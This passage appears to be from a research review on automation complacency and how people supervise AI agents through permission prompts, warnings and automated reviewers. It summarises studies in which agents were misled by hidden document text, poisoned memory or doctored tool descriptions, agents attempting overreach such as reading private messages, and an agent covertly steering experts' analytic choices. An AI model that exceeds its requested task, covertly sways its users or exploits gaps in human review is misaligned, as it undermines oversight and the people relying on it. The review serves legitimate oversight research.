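All these experiments required people to notice something. A control can also change what people choose to do, even when they have nothing to monitor.

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) tested this with privacy settings in *Misplaced Confidences*. In one experiment they invited students to create profiles for a new campus networking site. They told some students that they would publish every profile, and others that they would publish a random half. The second group revealed less about themselves, even though each profile was only half as likely to appear. The researchers' explanation is that leaving publication to chance took away the students' sense of control. (Mentioning a lottery might also have made the students think harder about publication, which would produce the same result.)

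Another of their experiments tested something closer to a permission setting. Participants answered sensitive questions about their own conduct, and some got explicit control over whether the researchers could publish the answers. Those with more control disclosed more, and to a wider audience. The control covered only part of the risk, because participants could decide what to release but not what readers did with it.

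This is one of the few laboratory results on how much people risk rather than how closely they pay attention. People with the control put more at stake, just as a developer might connect an agent to a work email account because it is supposed to ask before sending anything.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear, Collins and Rand (2020) showed true and false news headlines to 5,271 people recruited online. In one condition, some of the false headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings made people somewhat less likely to believe those headlines, but more likely to believe the headlines without warnings. In a follow-up with 1,568 people, participants who saw no warnings would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Participants who saw warnings on some headlines would have considered sharing 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning and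 36.2% of those without one.

On these figures, the warnings reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only if they cover more than about a third of them. (The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many headlines carry warnings. It would probably shrink if warnings were scarce.)

Taking a missing warning as a good sign makes sense if a fact-checker has reviewed every headline, but the warning may also be missing because nobody has checked yet. When the researchers also labeled some true headlines "verified", which made it clearer that an unlabeled headline might be unchecked, the side effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. A coding tool that flags some commands as risky creates the same ambiguity about the commands it doesn't flag.

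### What holds across studies, and whether experts are spared

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on monitoring and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey reached similar conclusions about automation bias, which occurs in both experts and beginners, and in teams as well as individuals.

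In one of the studies they drew on, air traffic controllers used an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Skitka also mentions a simulator study in which automation bias remained a problem among pairs of professional pilots.

Being an expert at a task is different from being practised at catching a machine's mistakes. An experienced pilot has watched an autopilot behave correctly for thousands of hours, and that experience makes checking seem pointless. There is no obvious reason why senior developers would be immune to this, although they should find it easier to recognise a dangerous command when they look.

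Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. They can still reduce it, as Skitka's explanation of the two errors cut the number of wrong instructions that students followed by about a third. Training that exposes people to actual failures is a separate approach.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Some researchers think the term "complacency" is misleading. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argued that missing a signal doesn't show that someone was complacent. A person watching several things has to look at each in turn, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss events that happen while they are looking elsewhere. To show that people were complacent, a researcher has to work out how often they should have looked and show that they looked less often.

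In Skitka's experiment, a gauge stayed in the red zone for ten seconds and then reset itself, so a student who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would have missed about half of the events that the aid failed to announce. That might have been a sensible schedule, since the aid announced 94% of events and the joystick task needed constant attention. Skitka didn't calculate the best schedule, so her results show that students with the aid checked less, but not necessarily that they checked too little. One hint that they did check too little is that they were no better at the joystick task than students without the aid, so they didn't seem to gain anything there from watching the gauges less.

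Dekker and Hollnagel went further in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that "complacency" only relabels what it is supposed to explain. Investigators might say that a pilot missed a fault because he was complacent, when their evidence that he was complacent is that he missed the fault. Such an explanation cannot be proved wrong, and it can make investigators feel that they have found a cause when they have only blamed someone.

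Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure these related concepts separately from the performance they are meant to explain, and can use them to make predictions that might fail. Complacency can meet the same standard if researchers record where people look. In the study of air traffic controllers, eye tracking showed that those who missed a conflict had looked at the radar display less. This avoids circular reasoning because the evidence of reduced checking comes from eye movements rather than from the missed conflict itself.

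The reply rebuts Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity, but it doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki. Eye tracking can show that people look less, but someone still has to decide how much looking would have been enough. So calling someone complacent is a judgement about trade-offs as well as an observation about behaviour.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that terms like "over-reliance" may lead organisations to misunderstand why people err with computer support, and so to choose remedies that don't work. An organisation that blames a lazy attitude will naturally tell people to be careful, but when Skitka told participants that they must verify every instruction, it made no measurable difference. If people err because other tasks take their attention, it makes more sense to change the tasks.

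### Short sessions, low stakes and students

Laboratory experiments need failures to happen often enough to be counted. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events in just over an hour of simulated flight. If it had failed once in 10,000 events, each student would have needed about 111 hours at the same pace to see one failure on average. Nobody runs experiments that long, so the laboratory can't reproduce the conditions that matter most for a good protection. People might become even less attentive over months of smooth operation, as the results on rare targets suggest, or a single scare might keep them alert for a year.

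The students in Skitka's experiments also faced no real consequences, since they took part for course credit and the gauges were simulated. Real consequences probably make people more careful, but the missed cancers in the hospital study show that they don't solve the problem. Students may miss more or less than professionals do, even if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that both groups are vulnerable.

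One limitation of the monitoring studies is that the experimenters decided how much work the automation did. Skitka's students faced 100 events whether or not they had the aid, and they couldn't respond to a helpful aid by taking on more tasks or leaving it to run unattended. People outside the laboratory can, so these experiments don't measure any harm that comes from using automation more.

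## Experiments with AI assistants and agents

In most of the laboratory studies, people watched gauges, radar displays or X-rays. In a few newer experiments, they supervise AI assistants and agents. These experiments show fairly clearly how much people miss. They are less informative about whether a protection causes people to miss things, because hardly any include a group that works without one.

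### How often people catch a dangerous action

The largest experiment is Anthropic's test of permission prompts in Claude Code. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command in their session. The classifier behind the company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could a difference between testers. Only testers who got through at least 50 prompts could see a dangerous command that late, and they may be the ones who click fastest. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command, so either explanation is possible.

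Fatigue was the smaller part of the problem. If all 1,053 testers had stayed as alert as they were early on, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved the other 874. Showing them fewer prompts would therefore have helped only a little.

The testers had no files of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than they would be on their own laptops, although knowing somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result when announcing its new default, which the result supported.

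People caught far more in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had requested, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as trying to read the user's private messages or to announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

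The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people's catch rates aren't always low. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". There were at most 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to judge the text of a command, and only one command per session was dangerous, the kind of rarity that made people miss targets in the baggage-screening experiments.

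Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either. Of the people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly about the trip, so they were evidently telling the actions apart. In this experiment, knowingly buying the $12 travel insurance counts as a failure of oversight, even if the participant wanted it.

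### Where people and an automated reviewer miss the same things

Anthropic scored the testers and the classifier on the same commands, so its counts also reveal how far their mistakes overlap. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier missed it | All commands |
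|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |
| Share that testers refused | 14.6% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

If the testers' and the classifier's mistakes were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6, and a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and classifiers. Tiredness can't explain the overlap, because the classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session ran.

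A person reviewing every command alongside the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the person's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the share would have been 90.5%. Both gains are small because these testers caught so few dangerous commands.

The testers approved commands by hand and had no reviewer to rely on, so the 5.2% measures how often unaided people caught the commands that a reviewer would have left to them, not complacency. People who relied on the reviewer would presumably catch even fewer.

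Unaided, the testers let 86.4% of the dangerous commands through. If a user with the classifier switched on stops looking and catches nothing, 11.0% get through. By the break-even formula, the number of dangerous commands would then have to grow 7.8 times to cancel the classifier's benefit. For someone who used to catch 60%, it would have to grow only 3.6 times. Careful users therefore have the most to lose from relaxing, and for users like these testers, inattention alone could hardly cancel the benefit.

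Users might delegate much more once the prompts are gone. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this because the testers worked on an assigned task. The 116 commands that the classifier missed might also have been more destructive than average, but Anthropic doesn't report how severe they were.

### What warnings do to attention and trust

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people recruited online to see whether a visible warning would keep them alert or reassure them. Each participant did three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing between job candidates or answering email. In every task the researchers misled the agent, for example with hidden text in a document, false information in its memory or a doctored description of one of its tools. The agent then produced a bad result while appearing to work normally.

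Participants saw one of three warnings. Some saw a disclaimer once, at the start. Others saw a small reminder next to every response. The rest saw an alert that halted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, and they had to acknowledge it before continuing. When Li and colleagues later asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, people had noticed something 8.6% of the time with the disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert.

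The disclaimer did badly, and only 24% of the people who saw it even registered that it was there. But 25% is also low for an alert that stops people in the middle of their work. Three-quarters of the time, participants with the alert still reported nothing unusual. The measure is generous too, because Li and colleagues counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing. Far fewer people could describe what had gone wrong: 2.7% with the disclaimer and, it seems, 17.2% with the alert. (In one passage the 2.7% refers to correct descriptions and in another to merely noticing.)

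The figures come from questionnaires, so they don't show how many of the people who noticed a problem went on to reject the agent's bad result, and they aren't catch rates like Anthropic's.

It is unclear how participants were assigned to the warnings. Li and colleagues write that they assigned them at random, in balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but two of their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The reported percentages fit only the uneven groups. For example, 20.0% is 36 of the 180 tasks completed by 60 people, but no whole number of people or tasks in a group of 103 comes to 20.0%. The overall rate of 14.1% also matches the uneven groups, while balanced groups would give about 18%.

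The same arithmetic shows that the 8.6% is a share of tasks (47 of 549), although the abstract presents it as a share of participants. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed a problem, apparently in at least one of their three tasks. That share is still low, but much higher than 8.6%.

Groups of 183, 60 and 60 would almost never occur if everyone had an equal chance of seeing each warning. The researchers may have run the disclaimer version first and added the others later, in which case the groups could differ in ways unrelated to the warnings. Li and colleagues also reserved some professional tasks for people with relevant backgrounds. Even so, the rise from 8.6% to 20% or more is large, and the warnings probably contributed to it. The difference between 20% and 25% is small enough to be chance, so this is not good evidence that an interrupting alert works better than a steady reminder.

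The alert helped most where people could check the result easily. It raised the share of people who noticed from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches, but only from 9% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues think that an interruption helps little when the checking that should follow is hard. This seems plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so the percentages are rough.

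People's opinions of their own vigilance poorly predicted whether they noticed problems. In one of Li and colleagues' tables, participants who said beforehand that they often double-check AI output noticed problems 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those who said they seldom do. People who felt confident of spotting errors did no better than those who didn't. In another comparison, those who noticed a problem had rated their vigilance slightly higher, but Li and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant in their text and not in their table. When the disclaimer was present, IT professionals noticed problems slightly less often than everyone else (6.8% against 9.6%). Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The result is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's more modest conclusion that expertise offers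 no immunity.

People who missed the problem often reported trusting AI systems more after the session. Li and colleagues say that this increase was often larger among those who had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional, who missed the attack despite the alert, still said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

This evidence is suggestive, but it falls well short of showing that warnings cause overconfidence. Nobody worked without a warning, so a smooth session with a capable agent might have raised trust anyway. Comparing only the people who missed the problem could also skew the result. If the alert helped moderately attentive people notice the problem, those who still missed it were the least attentive, and such people may be more trusting to start with. The questionnaires also described the manipulation to participants, apparently before they rated their change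 in trust, which makes the increase harder to interpret. Finally, Li and colleagues asked about trust but didn't test whether the more trusting participants checked less.

### Rules that users set in advance

Prompts interrupt people, so one alternative is to let users decide once, beforehand. Yan compared this with two other designs. Some participants were asked to approve each action. Others had an automated reviewer, a model whose decisions Yan had recorded before the experiment. It allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining participants set standing rules by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

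| | Approve every action | Automated reviewer | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules protected people least. After adjustment, participants who wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with the reviewer, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not clearly save time either, because writing them took most of the time people saved by seeing fewer prompts. They might have saved more in a longer session.

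Most of the rules left the decision for later. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically. A "Never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven overreach actions without interfering with the requested tasks, since none of them needed such information. Ten of the 35 participants chose it. The others couldn't have known they would never need an exception, so their caution about a blanket ban was reasonable.

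People also approved types of overreach they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants whether they would want an assistant to do various things. In the rules group, 56 later prompts concerned a type of overreach to which the participant had answered "Never", and participants approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or just gone along with the request.

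In a real product, a user's rules would also miss some of the tools they should block. Yan built a model that sorts an agent's tools into consequence categories so that rules can apply to them, and tested it separately. When Yan simulated "Never" rules, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. Participants in the experiment did not face this problem, because Yan had sorted their 18 actions by hand. A user who writes "Never delete anything" could easily assume that the rule covers every tool that deletes.

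Yan began by assigning people at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants ended up writing rules, so Yan recruited 19 more for that group alone. Random assignment doesn't guard against differences between these late recruits and the earlier participants, but any such differences don't seem to have affected the result much. Among the original 94, people with standing rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, a slightly larger gap than in the full sample.

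The uneven group sizes are a little worrying. If participants were equally likely to get each design, a split as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would occur by chance about once in 600 times. Perhaps people who had to write rules gave up more often, in which case those who finished may have been unusually agreeable or keen to get to the end.

The approval rates at the prompt are even harder to interpret. People in the other two groups saw a prompt for every overreach action, but those with standing rules saw one only if they had chosen "Ask me first". Someone who had chosen "Never" for private information was presumably among the most likely to refuse, but never saw a prompt for it. Leaving out the strictest people raises the approval rate even if nobody behaves differently. The 66.8% approval rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that writing rules makes people more willing to approve. Yan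 also treats it only as an association.

Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Participants with standing rules faced 245 overreach actions and approved 133 of them at a prompt. Even if they would have refused all 46 that never reached a prompt, their approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 40% for people who were prompted about every action. So if the groups were otherwise alike, something about the design may have made participants with standing rules more permissive. They may have felt that they had already made the important decisions when they wrote the rules. But the designs differed in several ways, and Yan didn't ask people for their reasons.

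Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, and none of their ratings differed reliably between standing rules and the alternatives. People whose assistant went ahead with 60% of overreaching actions felt about as much in control as those whose assistant went ahead with 40%. In Brandimarte and colleagues' privacy experiments, explicit control led people to disclose more. In both cases, feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well protected people were.

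### Better assistants and more willing users

Several experiments vary the assistant rather than the protection around it. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an AI system. Those with a higher-quality system spent less time and effort on the CVs and assessed them less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters.

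The better recommendations should have put their users ahead, but in this rare case the loss of care outweighed the improvement. The study compared a better system with a worse one, so it isn't an argument against using AI. It also tested recommendations about job candidates, not safety controls. But Dell'Acqua's proposed mechanism, that people have less reason to make an effort when the system is good, would apply equally to someone working with a good automated reviewer.

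*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023) is still the usual reference for overconfidence among programmers who use coding assistants. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, some of whom could use an assistant based on an early OpenAI model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect on code security. Among 58 students writing a program in C, those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

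Both experiments used models that are several generations out of date, so their bug counts are weak evidence about current agents. The false belief that the code was secure may last longer, because it depends on people as well as on the model. However, the participants in 2022 were confident in a code-writing tool that nobody had presented to them as a protection.

People may defer to today's models even when there is no mistake to catch. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse a dataset with Claude Code and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. The specialists had to make four choices between defensible options, such as which statistical method to use. For each choice, the researchers secretly had the agent favour one option, picked at random. The specialists went with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the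 50% expected by chance. When they had to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent swayed even specialists who had already taken a position. They were 53 percentage points more likely to change it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was less certain and could have been due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that suits the results, but the delay is unlikely to have mattered for the main finding because the effect was so large.

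Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) examines the assumption that experts who use an agent still make the important decisions themselves. The trial casts doubt on that assumption, because a person who absorbs the agent's reasoning this readily is not much of an independent check on it. The trial isn't evidence of automation bias, however, since that requires a mistake and both options were defensible.

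Deferring to the agent may still have been worthwhile, even if people lost a good deal of independence. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The article doesn't explain how the researchers chose the people who worked without the agent, so this comparison may be less trustworthy than the one based on coin flips.

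How much work people delegate also matters, but participants in most of these experiments had little say in it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Because participants chose how much to delegate, the invalid solutions may partly reflect who delegated more. Still, the break-even formula treats this combination of more completed work and more errors as growth in exposure.

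### Whether a safeguard makes people less careful

None of these experiments varies only whether a safeguard is present, or whether people believe one is, so the central claim that default protections lead people to check less remains untested for AI tools. A direct test would give two groups the same work and prompts but tell only one that an automated reviewer was also checking. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been more than enough for this. If 13.6% of people catch a dangerous command unaided, about 310 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate.

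The nearest thing to such a test is the comparison in Yan's experiment between people who approved every action and people who had an automated reviewer. Yan assigned both groups at random, and everyone in them saw prompts for the same seven overreach actions:

| Overreach action | Approved, no reviewer | Approved, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
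| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% |
| Delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 41% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% |

People with the reviewer approved more overreach in six of the seven cases, which is consistent with complacency. But the overall difference is under six percentage points and could well be due to chance. Treating every decision as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to +14 points, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person made seven of the decisions.

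The reviewer was not the only difference between the two groups. People without it answered 18 prompts instead of 10, so they had more opportunity to tire of them. People with it knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, so every prompt was a mild warning. Both differences should have led people with the reviewer to approve less, which could have hidden some complacency, though there may have been none.

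Even a clear difference would not have shown whether users notice an overreach action that the reviewer wrongly allowed, which is the most important case. The reviewer in Yan's experiment passed every overreach action to the user, so this case never arose.

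## Records from systems in use: security warnings, medical alerts and AI permission prompts

People in an experiment usually have less to lose than people doing their own work, and they know that someone else chose the task. Records from systems in use avoid both problems. Browser makers, security teams and hospitals kept such records long before AI agents existed, and many of the difficulties they had interpreting them also apply to records from AI agents.

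### Browser warnings

When a browser suspects that a website is dangerous, it can cover the page with a warning and leave the user to decide whether to continue. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, counted how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The share of warnings that people clicked through was:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
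|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The site can't prove its identity (a certificate warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, people heeded most of the warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found that people heeded far fewer, with click-through rates of 55% to 80% for similar Firefox certificate warnings. The wording had changed since then, but the laboratory setting probably affected the results too. In one of those studies, nearly half the participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's paid testers had the same two reasons to approve a dangerous command.

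Design may explain much of the gap of 37 percentage points between the two browsers' certificate warnings. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. Akhawe and Felt also found other differences that could account for part of the gap. Chrome didn't let people bypass certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out cases in which people would probably have been careful. The researchers estimated that this could explain up to 15 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving the same way in both.

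Extra clicks seemed to make little difference. Bypassing the malware warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Promoting the safe choice worked better. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes later research in which graphics that favoured the safe option greatly increased the number of people who took it, although few understood the threat. A warning can evidently steer people away from a danger they don't understand, but they may not recognise the next threat if it comes without a warning.

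People were also more willing to ignore the kind of warning that was more often wrong. Browsers' malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, whereas many certificate warnings came from harmless mistakes in setting up a website. This looks more like calibrated trust than carelessness. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that browsing history also affected whether people heeded Chrome's malware warning. Trust in a familiar site can mislead, though, because the site may load an advertisement from a malicious source, and a visitor may then dismiss a correct warning.

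Some of the records look like alert fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 82% of the time. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users clicked through those warnings 57% of the time. Users also clicked through the common error faster. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of fatigue, but they also suggested that the behavior could be rational. The common error appears on every visit to an affected site, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work. A regular visitor who has come to no harm has some reason to click through the common error quickly and hesitate over an expired certificate.

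A three-week field experiment provides stronger evidence of habituation. Researchers asked 102 American students to download and rate phone apps from a store that was secretly part of the study. The students knew they shouldn't install apps that requested any of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos. They saw fewer than five permission warnings a day, but the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 64%.

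The researchers varied the warning's appearance for some students. Those students' rejection rate fell only to 76%, while the rate for students who always saw the same design fell to 55%. Nothing bad happened to students in either group who installed a risky app, so both groups had the same reason to conclude that the warnings were false alarms. That reasoning can't easily explain why one group became so much less careful.

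Technical skill didn't reliably help in the browser records. People using Chrome's nightly test version, intended for advanced users, clicked through 55% of malware warnings, compared with 23% on the ordinary version. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and software choice is only a rough guide to skill, but it is consistent with the laboratory finding that experts are not immune.

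### When nearly every alarm is false

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate rather than a measurement.

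Most of these "false" alarms were what the analysts called benign triggers, in which the tool detects what it should but the activity is legitimate. For example, one company sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. `DROP TABLE` is also a database command that deletes a table of data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

Coding agents produce benign triggers all the time. For example, a reviewer may correctly flag a command as deleting a folder when the developer wants the folder gone. Better detection of deletions wouldn't prevent this alarm, because the reviewer would still need information about what the developer wants.

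Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured the problem at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Its network monitoring produced 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. If all nine members of the security team had spent eight hours a day reading alerts, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each. (From 2020, the centre dealt with some of the alerts automatically.)

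The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in the period, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. The team had one advantage over a developer answering prompts, because a single attack could set off many alerts, while an agent's dangerous command may produce only one prompt. One attack in November 2021 produced about 1,100 alerts, most of them after the attacker had taken over a server, so missing any particular alert hardly mattered.

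Alarms can be this unreliable even when the detector is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one action in 10,000 is dangerous and that an automated detector catches 90% of dangerous actions. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions it will raise about 0.9 real alarms and 100 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

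pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, a is the detector's catch rate and f is its false-alarm rate. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Dangerous actions (p) | Catch rate (a) | False-alarm rate (f) | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.09% |

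Catching every dangerous action barely raises the share of alarms that are real, while reducing false alarms raises it a lot. The last row shows a problem for AI companies. If a better model or a sandbox makes dangerous actions ten times rarer, the user is safer, but each alarm is about ten times less likely to be real, so the user has more reason to ignore it.

In the extreme case, a permission prompt appears before every command, so the share of prompts that precede a dangerous action equals the share of actions that are dangerous, which is one in 10,000 here.

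More than 99% of the alarms in the first row are false, but dismissing them all could still be a bad mistake. If a dangerous action takes 100 hours to repair and reading the alarms catches 60% of such actions, reading one alarm saves 32 minutes on average, compared with about 22 seconds for a prompt that appears before every command. The detector's alarms are therefore well worth reading. Users who get bored with them are responding to how often they are false and neglecting the damage that ignoring a real one could do.

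Alahmadi and colleagues recount that the American retailer Target installed a $1.6 million malware detector a few months before attackers broke into its network in 2013. The detector raised an alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The product could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Security centres often refuse to let a tool act on its own because false alarms have made them distrust it, so false alarms can leave an organisation without automated protection as well as making its staff less attentive.

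Doctors who prescribe by computer also get many alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. These figures don't show how often doctors made a mistake, because some overrides are sensible. When Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care, doctors had overridden 53% of them, and a review of a sample judged roughly half of the overrides appropriate. Separating sensible overrides from dangerous ones requires examining individual cases.

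### What approval rates reveal about users of AI agents

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August it put the figure at 97%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve reflexively, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate hardly measures vigilance when dangerous prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who rejects every dangerous one and nothing else will approve 99.9% of prompts, while a user who approves everything without looking will approve 100%.

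In practice, users reject 3% of prompts, which is 30 times the share that are dangerous in this example. Most rejections must therefore have other causes, such as an agent taking an approach the user dislikes. Users could reject 3% of prompts for such reasons and still approve every dangerous command.

The true rate of dangerous actions is uncertain, but other records suggest that few actions do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents that outside customers had built on the company's models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and many of those were probably things the user wanted, such as sending an email.

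When the approval rate rose from 93% to 97%, the share of prompts that users rejected fell by more than half. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved, or the users who objected most may have switched to the automated reviewer. Standing rules that exempt routine commands from prompts should leave a larger share of prompts that deserve refusal, which would push the approval rate down. Nobody can tell from these two numbers whether users' attention changed without knowing the size of each effect.

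Claude Code can describe what it plans to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. So the 97% doesn't come from a general habit of agreeing with the agent, at least when users see a description of the whole task.

But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. It involves choices about design and priorities, and a developer can reject it just to request a small change. Once the developer has agreed on a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable. The gap between 39% and 3% is what one would expect whether users were spending their attention sensibly or had stopped reading prompts. Planting dangerous commands among the prompts, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers, is a much better way to find out which is happening.

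Settings give clearer evidence of what users are willing to give up. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of them had a broad rule. About 5% of all active users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command run through a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent in practice, because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere.

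Someone who writes a rule letting Python run without a prompt may believe they have exempted only one familiar tool and that the prompts still guard against everything else. If so, they are overconfident in the prompts' coverage. But the settings don't show what users believe, and some will have understood the rule and accepted the risk.

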